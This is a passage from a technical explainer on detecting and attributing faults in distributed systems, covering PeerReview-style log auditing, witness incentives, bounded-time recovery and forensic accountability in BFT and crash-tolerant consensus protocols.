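Detecting commission faults takes *f* + 2 messages for every message sent, the original plus *f* + 1 copies. A faulty node may send conflicting messages to two correct nodes, neither of which can detect the fault from its own message, so at least one correct node has to learn of both. Sending copies of every message to the same *f* + 1 nodes ensures this with the fewest messages, since those nodes can't all be faulty.

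Detecting omission faults takes 3*f* + 4 messages per original message. A copy of a message doesn't prove that the sender also sent it to its destination, so each of the *f* + 1 checking nodes has to deliver the message itself and get a confirmation. Each checking node therefore adds three messages (one from the sender, one to the destination and one back), and the original adds one more.

These overheads grow linearly with the number of possible faults. Requiring all correct nodes to eventually agree on whom to accuse adds no overhead for commission faults, because a proof convinces every node that receives it, and the nodes need to broadcast it only once per culprit. For omission faults, however, a late message can invalidate an accusation, and every correct node must then drop it. In the worst case, this happens after every message. If half the nodes or more may be faulty, no trustworthy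 majority can track suspicions for the other nodes, and the overhead for omission faults rises to (|N| − 1)², which is quadratic in the size of the system.

In a system of 100 nodes with up to 60 faulty, this comes to 62 messages for commission faults, 184 for omission faults, and 9,801 for omission faults with agreement. If at most 10 nodes could be faulty, a committee of 21 could decide by majority which nodes to suspect and the rest could follow its decision, using roughly 2,100 messages. These are worst-case figures for detectors that never miss a detectable fault. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov expected that a detector allowed to miss a few would need far fewer messages.

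### Accusations without evidence

Long before anyone proposed signed logs, engineers were trying to identify faulty components by having them check each other. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, which appeared as a journal article the following year, considered a computer whose units test one another and give verdicts of "faulty" or "not faulty". A correct unit's verdict is always right, but a faulty unit may give either verdict. Somebody outside the system collects the verdicts and tries to work out which units are faulty. Preparata and colleagues had broken hardware in mind, but Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, observe that the faulty units behave in the way researchers now call Byzantine.

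Preparata and colleagues proved that identifying up to *t* faulty units takes at least 2*t* + 1 units, and that at least *t* others must test each one. Three units are therefore enough to find one faulty unit, but finding two takes five. Suppose three units, A, B and C, all test each other and return these verdicts:

| Tester | Verdict on A | Verdict on B | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Faulty | Faulty |
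| B | Faulty | – | Not faulty |
| C | Faulty | Not faulty | – |

Suppose unit A reports that B and C are faulty, while B and C each report that A is faulty and the other is correct. Either A is faulty, or B and C both are. If only one unit can be faulty, it must be A, but if two can be, the reports fit both explanations equally well. The general proof uses the same symmetry. When up to *t* units can be faulty and there are 2*t* or fewer in total, they can be split into two groups of at most *t*, where each group reports that its own members are correct and the other group's are faulty.

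A record of who has been right before doesn't necessarily help. *Distributed Corruption Detection in Networks* (2015), which applies the same model to corruption in social and economic networks, points out that a corrupt member may report accurately on some neighbours to seem truthful.

Suppose the three are nodes with signed logs, and B and C really are faulty. A produces a segment of B's log, signed by B, on which the replay fails, and a segment of C's log, signed by C, on which it also fails. An outsider can run both replays without trusting A. If A were the faulty one, it could not have produced either segment, because it can't forge the signatures. One correct node can therefore expose two faulty ones, or even twenty. Signed verdicts from A would not be enough, since a signature on "B is faulty" only proves that A said so. In their 2006 proposal, Haeberlen and colleagues named the ability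 to settle "he-said-she-said situations" between two nodes that accuse each other as one of the main advantages of evidence.

A good enough test can find a broken unit before it sends a wrong message, which auditing a log cannot do. Signatures also cannot show which reports are correct. If some weather stations in an area report a gale and others a breeze, signatures show only which station reported what. Without other evidence, there may be no alternative to accepting the majority's report, which works only if the correct stations outnumber the wrong ones.

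### Coming back under another name

A proof of misbehaviour identifies a signing key. If the operator can get a new key for free, the exposed node can return with a clean record. *The Difficulty of Accountability*, an early essay on peer-to-peer systems, sorts these systems by how much is known about their operators. Mixmaster, an anonymous email network with about 30 relays at known addresses, is at one end, and a bad reputation lasts there. Operators of systems further along use pseudonyms and can "simply disappear at any time and reappear as a completely new entity".

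The essay suggests two substitutes for a fixed identity. With a reputation system, others risk little on a newcomer and more as its record grows, so a node that abandons its name loses the trust it has earned. With micropayments, nodes pay for each small service separately, so a cheat can gain only a little at a time. Fully anonymous nodes can't build up a reputation, which leaves only payments. Both methods limit the damage from future faults without holding anyone accountable for past ones.

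PeerReview assumes that each node has a unique identity, which an authority can provide by issuing certificates. The choice of witnesses also depends on this assumption. In the peer-to-peer version, a node's witnesses are the nodes whose identifiers are closest to its own, so Haeberlen and colleagues insist that nodes not choose their own identifiers. Otherwise one operator could run several nodes with neighbouring identifiers and have them audit each other.

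### Witnesses who would rather not check

A node's signed log can't show whether a witness has checked it. Replaying another node's log takes processor time and bandwidth, and most of the benefit goes to others. A selfish witness can fetch the log, skip the replay and report nothing, exactly as an honest witness would if it had found no fault. MPI-SWS, the research institute where all three of PeerReview's authors worked, argues on its project page that accountability discourages selfish behaviour because the system will eventually detect every fault, but this assumes that witnesses do the replays. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's theory deliberately doesn't require a detector to catch faults in the detector itself, because that would take a second detector, which would need a third.

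Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014) concluded that PeerReview does not withstand selfish nodes, and designed FullReview, a protocol that does. (It is unrelated to the idealised design of the same name in the PeerReview paper.) They gave nodes incentives to follow the protocol and proved that complying is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no node can do better by deviating while all the others comply. They tested FullReview on a content distribution system and on onion routing, which provides anonymity by passing messages through several relays. It detected faults despite the selfish nodes, with slightly more overhead than PeerReview.

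The incentives include punishments, from a lower reputation to eviction, which are hard to get right on an unreliable network. In *A Framework for the Design Configuration of Accountable Selfish-Resilient Peer-to-Peer Systems*, Lena Cota, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2015) ran FullReview on a video-streaming system in which up to half the nodes were selfish and up to 5% of messages were lost. With harsher punishments, the system evicted more correct nodes. Two of the punishment settings they tried kept both selfish behaviour and wrongful evictions within acceptable limits. They then varied the time between audits under the stricter setting, but no interval they tried also kept bandwidth within the target. They therefore built a tool to search for workable settings automatically. PeerReview's guarantee that it never exposes a correct node doesn't extend to a system that can evict a node because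 of a bad connection.

Blockchain researchers use the term "verifier's dilemma" for the reluctance to check. In *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024) respond with fines and "forced errors", which ensure that there is always something for a diligent checker to find and a lazy one to miss. Many designs still don't address the problem. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) criticizes much of the work on storage protocols for assuming a majority of "naively honest" nodes, even though a self-interested storage provider bears at most a fraction of the losses that its shirking causes.

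A Nash equilibrium also doesn't rule out nodes deviating together. A node and its witnesses could all save effort by agreeing to skip each other's audits. In *AcTinG*, which describes a protocol for tracking freeloaders in content-sharing networks, Ben Mokhtar, Decouchant and Quéma wrote that earlier work had dealt well with selfish nodes acting alone, but that collusion among them remained an open issue.

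## What does accountability cost, and when is it enough?

Replaying other nodes' logs takes work, so a selfish witness might skip it, but masking takes more. To detect faults when up to *f* nodes are faulty, an accountable system needs *f* + 1 nodes for each task, one to carry it out and *f* to check it, so that at least one of the *f* + 1 is correct. Masking needs 3*f* + 1 replicas when messages can take arbitrarily long. With up to three faulty nodes, accountability needs 4 nodes and masking needs 10.

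### Why detection needs less hardware

A system that detects faults can also use smaller machines than one that masks them. A client of a masking system has to wait for most of the replicas to respond, so every replica must be able to handle the peak load. With detection, machines can check for faults later, so each one only has to handle the average load, as Haeberlen and colleagues pointed out in 2006.

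Suppose a service receives 300 requests per second on average and 900 at its peak. Masking three faults takes ten replicas that can each handle 900 requests per second. With detection, four machines still each process every request, but at the peak each machine answers only a quarter of them, or 225 per second, and checks the rest later. Each machine handles an average of 300 requests per second over the whole day, so it needs only slightly more capacity than that. The four machines together need a capacity of about 1,200 requests per second, compared with 9,000 for the ten replicas. This is a best case, because it assumes that the requests divide evenly among the machines and that checking an answer takes no more work than producing one.

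Masking three faults takes ten replicas only in the hardest case, when message delays are unpredictable and some nodes may be hostile. In *Do Not Overpay for Fault Tolerance!*, Roth and Haeberlen argue that engineers often use more protection than they need. If messages always arrive within a known time, seven replicas can mask three Byzantine faults. If the only danger is random memory corruption, a node can repeat each computation and shut itself down when the results differ. Random errors are unlikely to produce the same wrong result twice, though an attacker in control of the node could produce it every time. Detection therefore saves the most in the hardest case.

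### What PeerReview cost in tests

Haeberlen and colleagues measured PeerReview's costs in 2007 on servers with two 2.5 GHz processors, connected by a fast local network. They first timed a request for a network file server to do nothing. This is the worst case for PeerReview because the request involves almost no other work or delay.

| Configuration | Average time per call (microseconds) |
|---|---|
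| File server alone | 78 |
| With a separate program relaying its messages | 113 |
| With PeerReview, using dummy signatures | 144 |
| With PeerReview, using real signatures | 1,624 |

The call took about 21 times as long with PeerReview, almost entirely because of the signatures. Each call involves two messages, and the sender has to sign each one and the recipient has to check the signature. The extra 1.5 milliseconds matter for a program that makes many small requests over a local network, but not for one that communicates over the internet, where messages already take much longer.

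The delay would be different today. The tests used 1024-bit RSA keys, which are now too short to be secure, but processors and signature schemes have become much faster. Even in 2007, the ESIGN scheme could produce and check both signatures in under 250 microseconds on the same machines.

Replay still reduces throughput on newer hardware. In a second test, four file servers each had two of the others as witnesses, so each server processed its own requests and replayed those of two more. Each server's throughput fell to about a third, as expected, since with *w* witnesses per node, each node has roughly 1/(*w* + 1) of its capacity left for its own clients. If the four servers only had to detect a single faulty node, one witness each would be enough, and together they could do the work of two unprotected servers. Four replicas that mask one fault do the work of only one unprotected server,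 because they all carry out every request.

Witnesses can also postpone the replays. When requests came in short bursts and the witnesses audited between bursts, the servers handled almost as many requests as they did without PeerReview.

To measure network traffic, Haeberlen and colleagues replayed one day of messages from a peer-to-peer email system with 25 users. With five witnesses per node, average traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second per node. Most of the increase came from sending logs to witnesses, which grows in proportion to the number of witnesses, and from passing authenticators between witness groups, which grows with the square of that number. Storage was a smaller problem, with each node's log growing by 14.4 megabytes an hour, or roughly 125 gigabytes a year, regardless of how many witnesses it had.

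### How many witnesses are enough?

Every faulty node needs at least one correct witness. In a system of 1,000 nodes of which at most 10% are faulty, a faulty node could have as many as 99 faulty witnesses, so each node needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that at least one is correct.

Far fewer are enough if the system chooses witnesses at random and its operators accept a very small risk. Let *N* be the number of nodes, φ the largest fraction that may be faulty, and *P* the acceptable probability that some node has only faulty witnesses. Haeberlen and colleagues give the number of witnesses per node as

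*w* = ⌈ ln(1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*)) / ln φ ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For *N* = 1,000, φ = 0.1 and *P* = one in a million, the formula gives 9. The chance that nine randomly chosen witnesses are all faulty is about 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. With 1,000 groups of witnesses, the chance that at least one group is entirely faulty is about 1,000 times higher, or one in a million. A system ten times larger needs only one more witness per node.

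Part of the traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses, so using 9 witnesses instead of 100 reduces that part more than a hundredfold. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email system could support about 130 nodes on home broadband connections if it had to catch every detectable fault. It could support more than 10,000 with smaller witness groups and with nodes forwarding only a random sample of authenticators, if each of these shortcuts was allowed a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

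The formula assumes that nodes fail independently. If an attacker can use the same software flaw to take over all of a node's witnesses, nine witnesses may be no better than one.

### What gets out between audits

In the file-server and email tests, nodes could hold authenticators for up to five seconds before forwarding them, and witnesses audited nodes every ten seconds. A fault could therefore continue for about 15 seconds before a witness had the records to expose it. A server giving 100 wrong answers per second would send up to 1,500 in that time. If the witnesses delayed their audits for 12 hours to save capacity for clients, the number would rise to 4.3 million. The server would send more wrong answers while the witnesses replayed the log and distributed the evidence.

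More frequent audits help when each fault does a little harm, such as a video-streaming node failing to forward part of a film, but not when a fault does all its damage at once, such as deleting the last copy of a document or giving cash to the wrong person.

Detection is better suited to reversible harm. A file system with regular backups can return to an earlier version after a fault, but only if a witness finds the fault before corrupted data has replaced the good backups. A monthly audit is too infrequent if an organisation keeps its backups for a week.

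An error can also start out reversible and become permanent. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2015), in *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule*, give the example of a customer who gets too little change in a shop. If the clerk notices immediately, he can hand over the rest, and hiring a second clerk to check every transaction would waste money. Once the customer has left, the clerk may be unable to correct the mistake. The time available for detection therefore depends on the application, and PeerReview, which guarantees only eventual detection, may detect a fault too late.

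However, irreversible harm does not always call for masking. An engineering textbook, LibreTexts' *Wrapping Up Reliability*, compares a radiation therapy machine with a deep-space probe. The probe has to mask its faults because the mission depends on it continuing to work. The therapy machine should stop when it detects a fault. Masking the fault might even be a mistake, since it is safer to find the cause before treating anyone else. But the machine has to detect the fault before it delivers the dose, because auditing its log afterwards would not protect the patient. For example, two components could calculate the dose separately, and the machine could refuse to operate unless they agree.

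### ZZ: waking more replicas when answers differ

Comparing two answers shows that something is wrong but not which answer is right. Wood, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution*, designed a system for data centres that calls in further replicas only when it needs to settle this question. (BFT stands for Byzantine fault tolerance, the usual name for masking Byzantine faults.)

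ZZ separates two jobs that Castro and Liskov's replicas do together, agreeing on the order of requests and executing them. In fast protocols, agreement adds less than 10 microseconds per request, while a web server or database may spend several milliseconds or more executing the request. ZZ therefore keeps 3*f* + 1 replicas for ordering but normally uses only *f* + 1 for execution. Another *f* execution replicas are virtual machines that are paused in memory or stored on disk.

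Suppose at most one replica of each kind can be faulty, and a client asks to withdraw 30 from a balance of 100:

1. Four ordering replicas agree on the position of the request.
2. Two execution replicas process it. If both answer 70, the client accepts the answer, because at least one of the two must be correct.
3. If one answers 70 and the other 700, or one takes too long, the ordering replicas wake a third execution replica.
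4. The third replica also answers 70. The client accepts this answer, and ZZ shuts down the replica that answered 700.

The client has to wait longer but never accepts the wrong answer. When the third replica wakes up, it keeps the wait short by fetching only the data that each request needs and checking it against digests that the other replicas recorded earlier. It copies the rest of the database in the background.

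The average number of active execution replicas is less than (1 + *r*)*f* + 1, where *r* is the probability that ZZ has to wake the sleeping replicas. If each replica has a 1% chance of being faulty and *f* is 1, then *r* is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, assuming no false alarms. ZZ would then run about 2.02 execution replicas on average, instead of the three it would need to settle every disagreement immediately.

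In a test with four web services sharing four machines, where each request took 10 milliseconds to process, ZZ handled 33% more requests than a system that always ran 2*f* + 1 execution replicas. When requests took only 0.1 milliseconds, a conventional system in which every replica both ordered and executed requests was faster, because ordering then took most of the time.

If ZZ's active replicas all make the same mistake, their answers match and nothing wakes the sleeping replicas. The sleeping replicas are also rarely used components, which the LibreTexts textbook advises against because they can deteriorate without anyone noticing until they are needed. ZZ may also shut down a correct but slow replica. This does little harm when the only consequence is a restart, but it would be unacceptable in a system that punished the replica's operator.

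### Bounded-time recovery: limiting how long a fault lasts

Chen and colleagues proposed bounded-time recovery for systems that cannot wait for another replica to wake up but can survive a short run of wrong outputs. A system offers recovery with a time bound *R* if its outputs are correct whenever no new fault has appeared in the previous *R* seconds. If *R* is zero, the system has to mask every fault, and if *R* has no limit, it only has to recover eventually.

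Chen and colleagues had in mind computers that control physical equipment. An aircraft has enough inertia that a very short malfunction in its flight controls won't push it outside its safe range. *GeoShield* (Cai and Phan, 2025) cites similar tolerances for other systems, including 500 milliseconds for building control and 2 seconds for a power grid that has to disconnect customers when its frequency drops.

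An attacker who controls several nodes could start a new fault each time the system recovers from the last. If each recovery takes up to *R* seconds, *f* faulty nodes could cause wrong outputs for *f* × *R* seconds. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend setting *R* to *D*/*f*, where *D* is how long the equipment can go without correct outputs before damage occurs. If a power grid can tolerate 2 seconds without correct outputs and up to four nodes may be faulty, the system should recover from each fault within half a second.

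*REBOUND* (Gandhi, Roth and colleagues, 2021) was the first of these systems to handle Byzantine faults. According to Cai and Phan, each task runs on *f* + 1 nodes, which sign their results and send them to each other. If a node receives a result that differs from its own, it sends the others a proof of misbehaviour, and they repeat the calculation. They then add the accused node to their list of faulty nodes if its result was wrong, or the accuser if the result was right.

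As in PeerReview, missing messages are harder to attribute. REBOUND's nodes know when each message is due and the maximum network delay, so they can tell when one is late. They then declare the link between sender and receiver faulty and stop using it, without having to decide which of the two is at fault. Chen and colleagues had suggested that a node with many faulty links could eventually be identified as the likely cause.

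Every node also stores precomputed schedules for each combination of failed nodes and links. When a node receives evidence of a fault, it switches to the matching schedule, which moves the faulty node's tasks elsewhere and may drop less important ones. For example, an aircraft could lose in-flight entertainment before flight control. Nodes with the same evidence will choose the same schedule, so they don't need to vote on it.

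The project page *BTR for CPS* (bounded-time recovery for cyber-physical systems) describes a simulated attack on a car's cruise control in which the car misbehaved for only tens of milliseconds before REBOUND restored normal operation. But this speed depends on a reliable network with known delays. If evidence of a fault is lost in transit, the nodes that should have received it will keep operating as before.

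Cai and Phan deal with this problem in systems spread over long distances, such as railways. Each region expects regular signed confirmations that the messages it receives from other regions are correct, rather than relying on a warning when something goes wrong. If a confirmation is missing or late, the region starts its recovery procedure, which may mean switching to a restricted safe mode. A lost message can no longer hide a fault, but it can interrupt the service when nothing else is wrong. Much of their design is meant to stop faulty nodes from causing such interruptions by deliberately delaying messages.

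*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to groups of robots, using audits like PeerReview's. Each robot has two small trusted chips that cost about €3 each. One records the robot's sensor readings, and the other records its motor commands and the messages it sends and receives. Other robots replay its log and return a token if they find no fault. The second chip disables the robot unless it keeps collecting fresh tokens from *f* + 1 others. A robot that refuses to be audited therefore soon stops moving, whereas in PeerReview it would only come under suspicion.

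In a simulation of 25 robots travelling to a common destination, one compromised robot sent out false positions for the others. Without RoboRebound, the correct robots stayed away from the destination to avoid collisions with robots that weren't there. With RoboRebound, the compromised robot briefly disturbed the group before its tokens expired, and the others then reached the destination.

The simulated robots requested audits every four seconds, and their tokens remained valid for somewhat longer. Some warehouse robots can move at 8 metres per second, so with these settings a compromised one could travel more than 32 metres before it stopped. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that it may crash into another robot in that time, and suggest keeping the robots some distance apart. In a crowded warehouse, the audits would also have to be much more frequent.

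## How do voting protocols name culprits after agreement breaks?

An accountable Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol combines masking with accountability. It masks faults as usual while fewer than a third of its nodes are faulty. If a third or more are faulty and correct nodes commit conflicting decisions, the messages that the correct nodes already hold prove which nodes caused the conflict.

*Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2021) proves two limits that apply when messages may take arbitrarily long. A protocol that reaches agreement with fewer than a third of its nodes faulty cannot also guarantee agreement when a third or more are faulty, even if it is allowed to stop making decisions. Nor can any check guarantee to find even one culprit before a second node commits a conflicting decision.

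### Two quorums and 34 culprits

Suppose 100 replicas vote on which payment to commit next, and a payment needs a quorum of 67 votes. Two quorums contain 134 votes between them, but there are only 100 replicas, so at least 34 replicas must belong to both.

If at most 33 replicas are faulty, at least one of those 34 is correct and votes only once in each round, so two conflicting payments can't both get a quorum.

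Suppose 34 replicas are faulty, and a network failure splits the other 66 into two groups of 33. The faulty replicas vote with both groups. One group commits a payment to Alice with 33 + 34 = 67 votes, and the other commits a payment of the same money to Bob, also with 67 votes. Once the groups reconnect, they can compare the two sets of signed votes. The 34 replicas that signed votes in both sets are the culprits, and anyone with the replicas' public keys can check this without trusting either group.

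If 50 replicas are faulty, the proof may identify only 34 of them, because only 34 have to vote twice to cause the conflict. The other 16 can vote once each, as correct replicas do. The proof also requires contradictory votes, so it can't identify any faulty replicas if all 100 replicas vote for the same wrong payment.

### When nobody votes twice in the same round

Faulty replicas can also cause a conflict without voting twice in any round. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually called PBFT, replicas vote in numbered views, each led by a different replica. If a view makes no progress, the next leader takes over. By then some replica may already have committed a payment without the others knowing, so the protocol has to prevent the new leader from getting a different one committed.

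The protocol uses locks to restrict how replicas vote. A replica that sees a quorum of first-stage votes for a payment locks on that payment and votes only for it in later views. The replica may vote for a different payment only if the new leader presents a status certificate showing that the different payment is safe. The certificate is a set of signed reports from 67 replicas about their latest locks.

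Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, describe how faulty replicas can abuse this rule. With 100 replicas, let groups A and B each contain 33 correct replicas, and let group F contain 34 faulty ones:

1. In view 1, A and F vote for the payment to Alice. One correct replica collects all 67 votes and commits it. The replicas in A and F should now be locked on this payment, but B has heard nothing about it.
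2. In view 2, the new leader collects lock reports from B and F. The replicas in B truthfully report older locks. Those in F also report older locks, which is a lie.
3. The leader proposes the payment to Bob and attaches the 67 reports. The replicas in A check the reports and give up their locks, as the protocol allows.
4. The payment to Bob gets a quorum, and another correct replica commits it.

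No replica has voted twice in the same view. The replicas in A followed the rules even if they voted for Alice in view 1 and for Bob in view 2, so punishing every replica that voted for both payments would punish innocent ones.

An investigator finds the proof by comparing the 67 votes that committed Alice's payment with the 67 lock reports in view 2. A appears only among the votes and B only among the reports, but the 34 replicas in F appear in both, so they voted for Alice's payment and then reported an older lock. If several views passed between the two decisions, the investigator must find the first view in which a conflicting lock formed, because correct replicas may also have changed their locks after it.

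Some protocols do not keep the records this comparison needs. Tendermint, which many blockchains (shared ledgers built from batches of transactions called blocks) run on, lets a new leader propose without first collecting lock reports. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), a survey of research on Tendermint, calls the offence of dropping a lock without justification "amnesia". The signed votes alone do not prove amnesia, and Tendermint does not punish it. To trace it, someone would have to collect the votes that correct nodes saw and check each against the lock or quorum that should have justified it.

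### How much evidence a protocol leaves

Sheng and colleagues defined a measure of how well a protocol supports this kind of investigation. Let *t* be the largest number of faulty replicas that the protocol can mask, out of *n* = 3*t* + 1 replicas. The protocol has (*m*, *k*, *d*)-forensic support if, whenever more than *t* but at most *m* replicas are faulty and two correct replicas output conflicting values, a client with all the messages received by *k* correct replicas can prove that at least *d* replicas are faulty.

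They applied this measure to several protocols, some in more than one version. All the versions are equally safe as long as no more than *t* replicas are faulty.

| Protocol version | Most faulty replicas (*m*) | Correct replicas' records needed (*k*) | Culprits proved (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | 2*t* | 1 | *t* + 1 |
| HotStuff-view | 2*t* | 1 | *t* + 1 |
| VABA | 2*t* | 1 | *t* + 1 |
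| HotStuff-hash | 2*t* | *t* + 1 | *t* + 1 |
| HotStuff-null | *t* + 1 | 2*t* | 1 |
| PBFT with authentication codes | *t* + 1 | 2*t* | 0 |
| Algorand | *t* + 1 | 2*t* | 0 |

With 100 replicas, the signature-based version of PBFT can identify 34 culprits from one correct replica's records if at most 66 replicas are faulty. That replica supplies the status certificate, and the client already has the votes for the earlier payment, which came with the reply. With 67 faulty replicas, the protocol can't guarantee that it will identify any. The faulty replicas can then form a quorum on their own, and Civit and colleagues explain that such a coalition can rewrite the whole history so that an outside client can't tell true answers from false ones.

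The version of PBFT that uses message authentication codes cannot identify the faulty replicas, because anyone who shares a key can forge a vote. Suppose there are four replicas. Replicas 0 and 1 tell a client that request A comes next, while replicas 2 and 3 tell it that request B does. Replicas 0 and 1 present votes for A from themselves and replica 2. Replicas 2 and 3 present votes for B from themselves and replica 1. Replicas 0 and 1 may be faulty and have forged replica 2's vote, or replicas 2 and 3 may be faulty and have forged replica 1's. The client sees the same records in both cases, so any rule for assigning blame would sometimes blame correct replicas.

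HotStuff, a more recent protocol, reduces traffic by leaving out the status certificate. A new leader sends only the most recent quorum certificate it knows of, a set of votes from a quorum in some earlier view. A replica may give up its lock only if this certificate is newer than the lock. To prove that a replica broke this rule, an investigator has to show which certificate the replica relied on. In HotStuff-view, each vote includes the view number of that certificate, so the votes are sufficient proof. In HotStuff-hash, each vote includes only a hash, and the investigator has to find a correct replica that still has the leader's message that matches it. In HotStuff-null, votes include neither, so a culprit can refuse to reveal the message it received.

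Adding one number to each vote makes it possible to identify *t* + 1 culprits instead of one, although it changes nothing while the protocol is working properly. Threshold signatures, a common optimisation, can also destroy evidence, because they combine many votes into one short signature that anybody can check quickly but that doesn't show who voted. Sheng and colleagues replaced them with signatures that list the signers, which makes messages somewhat larger.

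In Algorand, a self-selected committee decides for all the replicas, and a client cannot identify any culprits even if it has every correct replica's records. Sheng and colleagues also proved that protocols with only 2*t* + 1 replicas, which rely on messages arriving within a known time, can never guarantee identifying more than one culprit, because two groups of *t* + 1 replicas may share only one member.

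### Polygraph: no value without a justification

Civit and colleagues judged some of the same protocols more harshly, stating that PBFT, HotStuff and Tendermint are not accountable. They disagree with Sheng and colleagues mostly because the two groups define accountability differently. Civit and colleagues require every correct node to end up with a proof, whereas Sheng and colleagues let a client ask replicas for their records.

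Attaching past messages to each new proposal can meet the stricter definition only if the attached history is long enough. Otherwise, faulty leaders can control one view after another until the incriminating lock reports are too old to be included, and then refuse to hand them over. Civit and colleagues calculated that a long enough history would take at least on the order of *n*⁵ bits of communication, ignoring signature size.

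Their own protocol, Polygraph, needs on the order of *n*⁴. In the protocol's basic form, nodes choose between 0 and 1. In each numbered round, they exchange their current estimates, then sign and send "echoes" of the values they received. A node waits for echoes from *n* − *t* nodes, or 67 out of 100. If all of these echoes contain the same value, the node adopts it as its estimate, and also commits it if it matches the round number (1 in odd rounds, 0 in even rounds). If the echoes are mixed, the node adopts the value that matches the round number and continues.

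Polygraph holds nodes accountable by making them justify their values. A node that commits a value sends the others a *certificate*, the 67 signed echoes that justify its decision. A node that carries an estimate into the next round must attach a *ledger*, a set of signed echoes that justifies the estimate. After the first two rounds, correct nodes discard any estimate that arrives without a valid ledger.

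Suppose node P commits 1 in round 3, and its certificate contains 67 echoes of 1. For node Q to commit 0 later, some node must carry 0 into round 4. Since 0 does not match round 3, the ledger for that value must contain 67 echoes from round 3 with only the value 0. The certificate and the ledger share at least 34 signers, each of which signed conflicting echoes in the same round. If Q commits in round 5 or later, it will also have received that ledger, because the rules require nodes to pass it on for one more round.

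In this way, Polygraph ensures that a conflict between decisions in different rounds always involves a double signature within one round. Unlike PeerReview, it doesn't need a faulty node to hand over its log, because the correct nodes already have the evidence when the conflict occurs. This works for any number of faulty nodes, as long as there are at least two correct nodes that can disagree.

Polygraph sends larger messages than the protocol it is based on, whose traffic grows with *n*³. A version for arbitrary values still processed more than 10,000 transactions per second on 80 machines across several continents.

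### Adding a confirmation step

Polygraph depends on the details of one particular protocol. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *As easy as ABC*, found a way to make almost any agreement protocol accountable without looking inside it. They add a final step, known as an accountable confirmer:

1. The nodes run the existing protocol until it gives them a value.
2. Each node signs a confirmation of that value and sends it to all the others.
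3. A node commits the value only after receiving *n* − *t* matching confirmations.

With 100 nodes, a node needs 67 confirmations to commit a value. If two correct nodes commit different values, at least 34 nodes have signed confirmations for both. A correct node never signs more than one confirmation for the same decision, so those nodes are faulty. The proof uses only the confirmations, so it holds however many rounds the protocol went through and however the faulty nodes manipulated it.

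In normal operation, the extra step takes two rounds of communication and on the order of *n*² bits. After a conflict, finding the culprits takes on the order of *n*³ messages, and the researchers proved that no accountable protocol of this kind can do better. Their version uses threshold signatures to save bandwidth, but proofs of guilt contain only individual signatures, because if too many nodes are faulty, they may be able to forge a correct node's share of a threshold signature.

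The confirmer does not identify every attack on the original protocol. Suppose faulty nodes get half of the correct nodes to accept one value and half to accept another, but then send no confirmations. Neither value gets 67 confirmations, so the system stops instead of splitting, and no node has signed anything contradictory. The confirmer is guaranteed to identify culprits only when correct nodes commit different values.

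### Protocols that expect only crashes

Many company databases and other internal systems use Raft or Paxos, two protocols that assume nodes may crash but never lie. They need only 2*f* + 1 nodes to survive *f* crashes, because any two majorities have at least one member in common. But a single corrupt node can break them. Tang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *CFT-Forensics*, describe two such attacks, which can be illustrated with five nodes:

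- **A corrupt leader** sends one log entry to two followers and a different entry to the other two. Together with the leader, each pair makes a majority of three, so both entries are committed in the same position.
- **A corrupt voter** helps two other nodes commit an entry. It then votes for a new leader that has never seen this entry, although the rules forbid voting for a candidate whose log is less up to date than the voter's own. The new leader is honest, but it commits a different entry in the same position.

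CFT-Forensics links log entries in a hash chain and has the leader sign them. The other nodes sign their votes and their confirmations that they have stored an entry. The resulting *commitment certificate* proves which majority stored an entry, and the resulting *leader certificate* proves which majority elected a leader.

After a conflict, an auditor collects these records and finds the first entry on which two correct nodes differ. If the same leader proposed both versions, its two signatures prove it guilty. If different leaders proposed them, the auditor compares the commitment certificate for one version with the leader certificate of the other leader. At least one node signed both, which shows that it broke the voting rules. The auditor may find only one culprit, since one is enough to cause the conflict.

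PeerReview could do the same job, but it logs every message. By the researchers' calculations, CFT-Forensics adds 58% less traffic than PeerReview when the leader copies entries to the other nodes, even with PeerReview's witnesses switched off. In tests, a version of Raft with CFT-Forensics reached 87.8% of ordinary Raft's maximum throughput and added 44 milliseconds of delay. In a prototype of a central bank's digital currency running over a wide-area network, it reached 97.8% of the throughput and added 326 milliseconds. An organisation that can't easily replace its protocol with a Byzantine fault-tolerant one can therefore get evidence of a lie with fairly low overhead, although the lie will still take effect.

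### Who is to blame for a stalled vote?

Faulty nodes can also attack a system by doing nothing. If 34 of 100 replicas stop voting, the remaining 66 can't form a quorum of 67, and no payment goes through. This silence doesn't prove that any replica is faulty, because none has signed contradictory messages and the missing votes may just be delayed.

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) works out when the culprits can be identified after a protocol stops making decisions. It calls a network *x*-partially synchronous if, over any sufficiently long period, messages fail to arrive within a known time for at most a fraction *x* of the period. For protocols with the best possible fault tolerance, it proves that the culprits can be identified only if *x* is less than one half and fewer than half of the nodes are faulty. If delays are completely unpredictable, the culprits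 cannot be identified. By contrast, the right protocol can identify the culprits behind conflicting decisions regardless of delays, even if all but two nodes are faulty.

In one method, each node signs a list of the nodes it blames whenever a view makes no progress. If messages arrived on time in that view, correct nodes don't blame each other, and since most nodes are correct, a majority can't blame a correct node. So if messages arrived on time in more than half of the views, any node that a majority blamed in more than half of the views must be faulty.

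Faulty nodes can evade this simple rule by taking turns staying silent. Suppose 49 of 100 nodes are faulty, and messages arrive on time in 51% of the views. Stalling a view with a correct leader takes 34 silent nodes. If the faulty nodes take turns, each is silent in about 69% of the timely views but only 35% of all views, which is too few for the rule to identify any of them.

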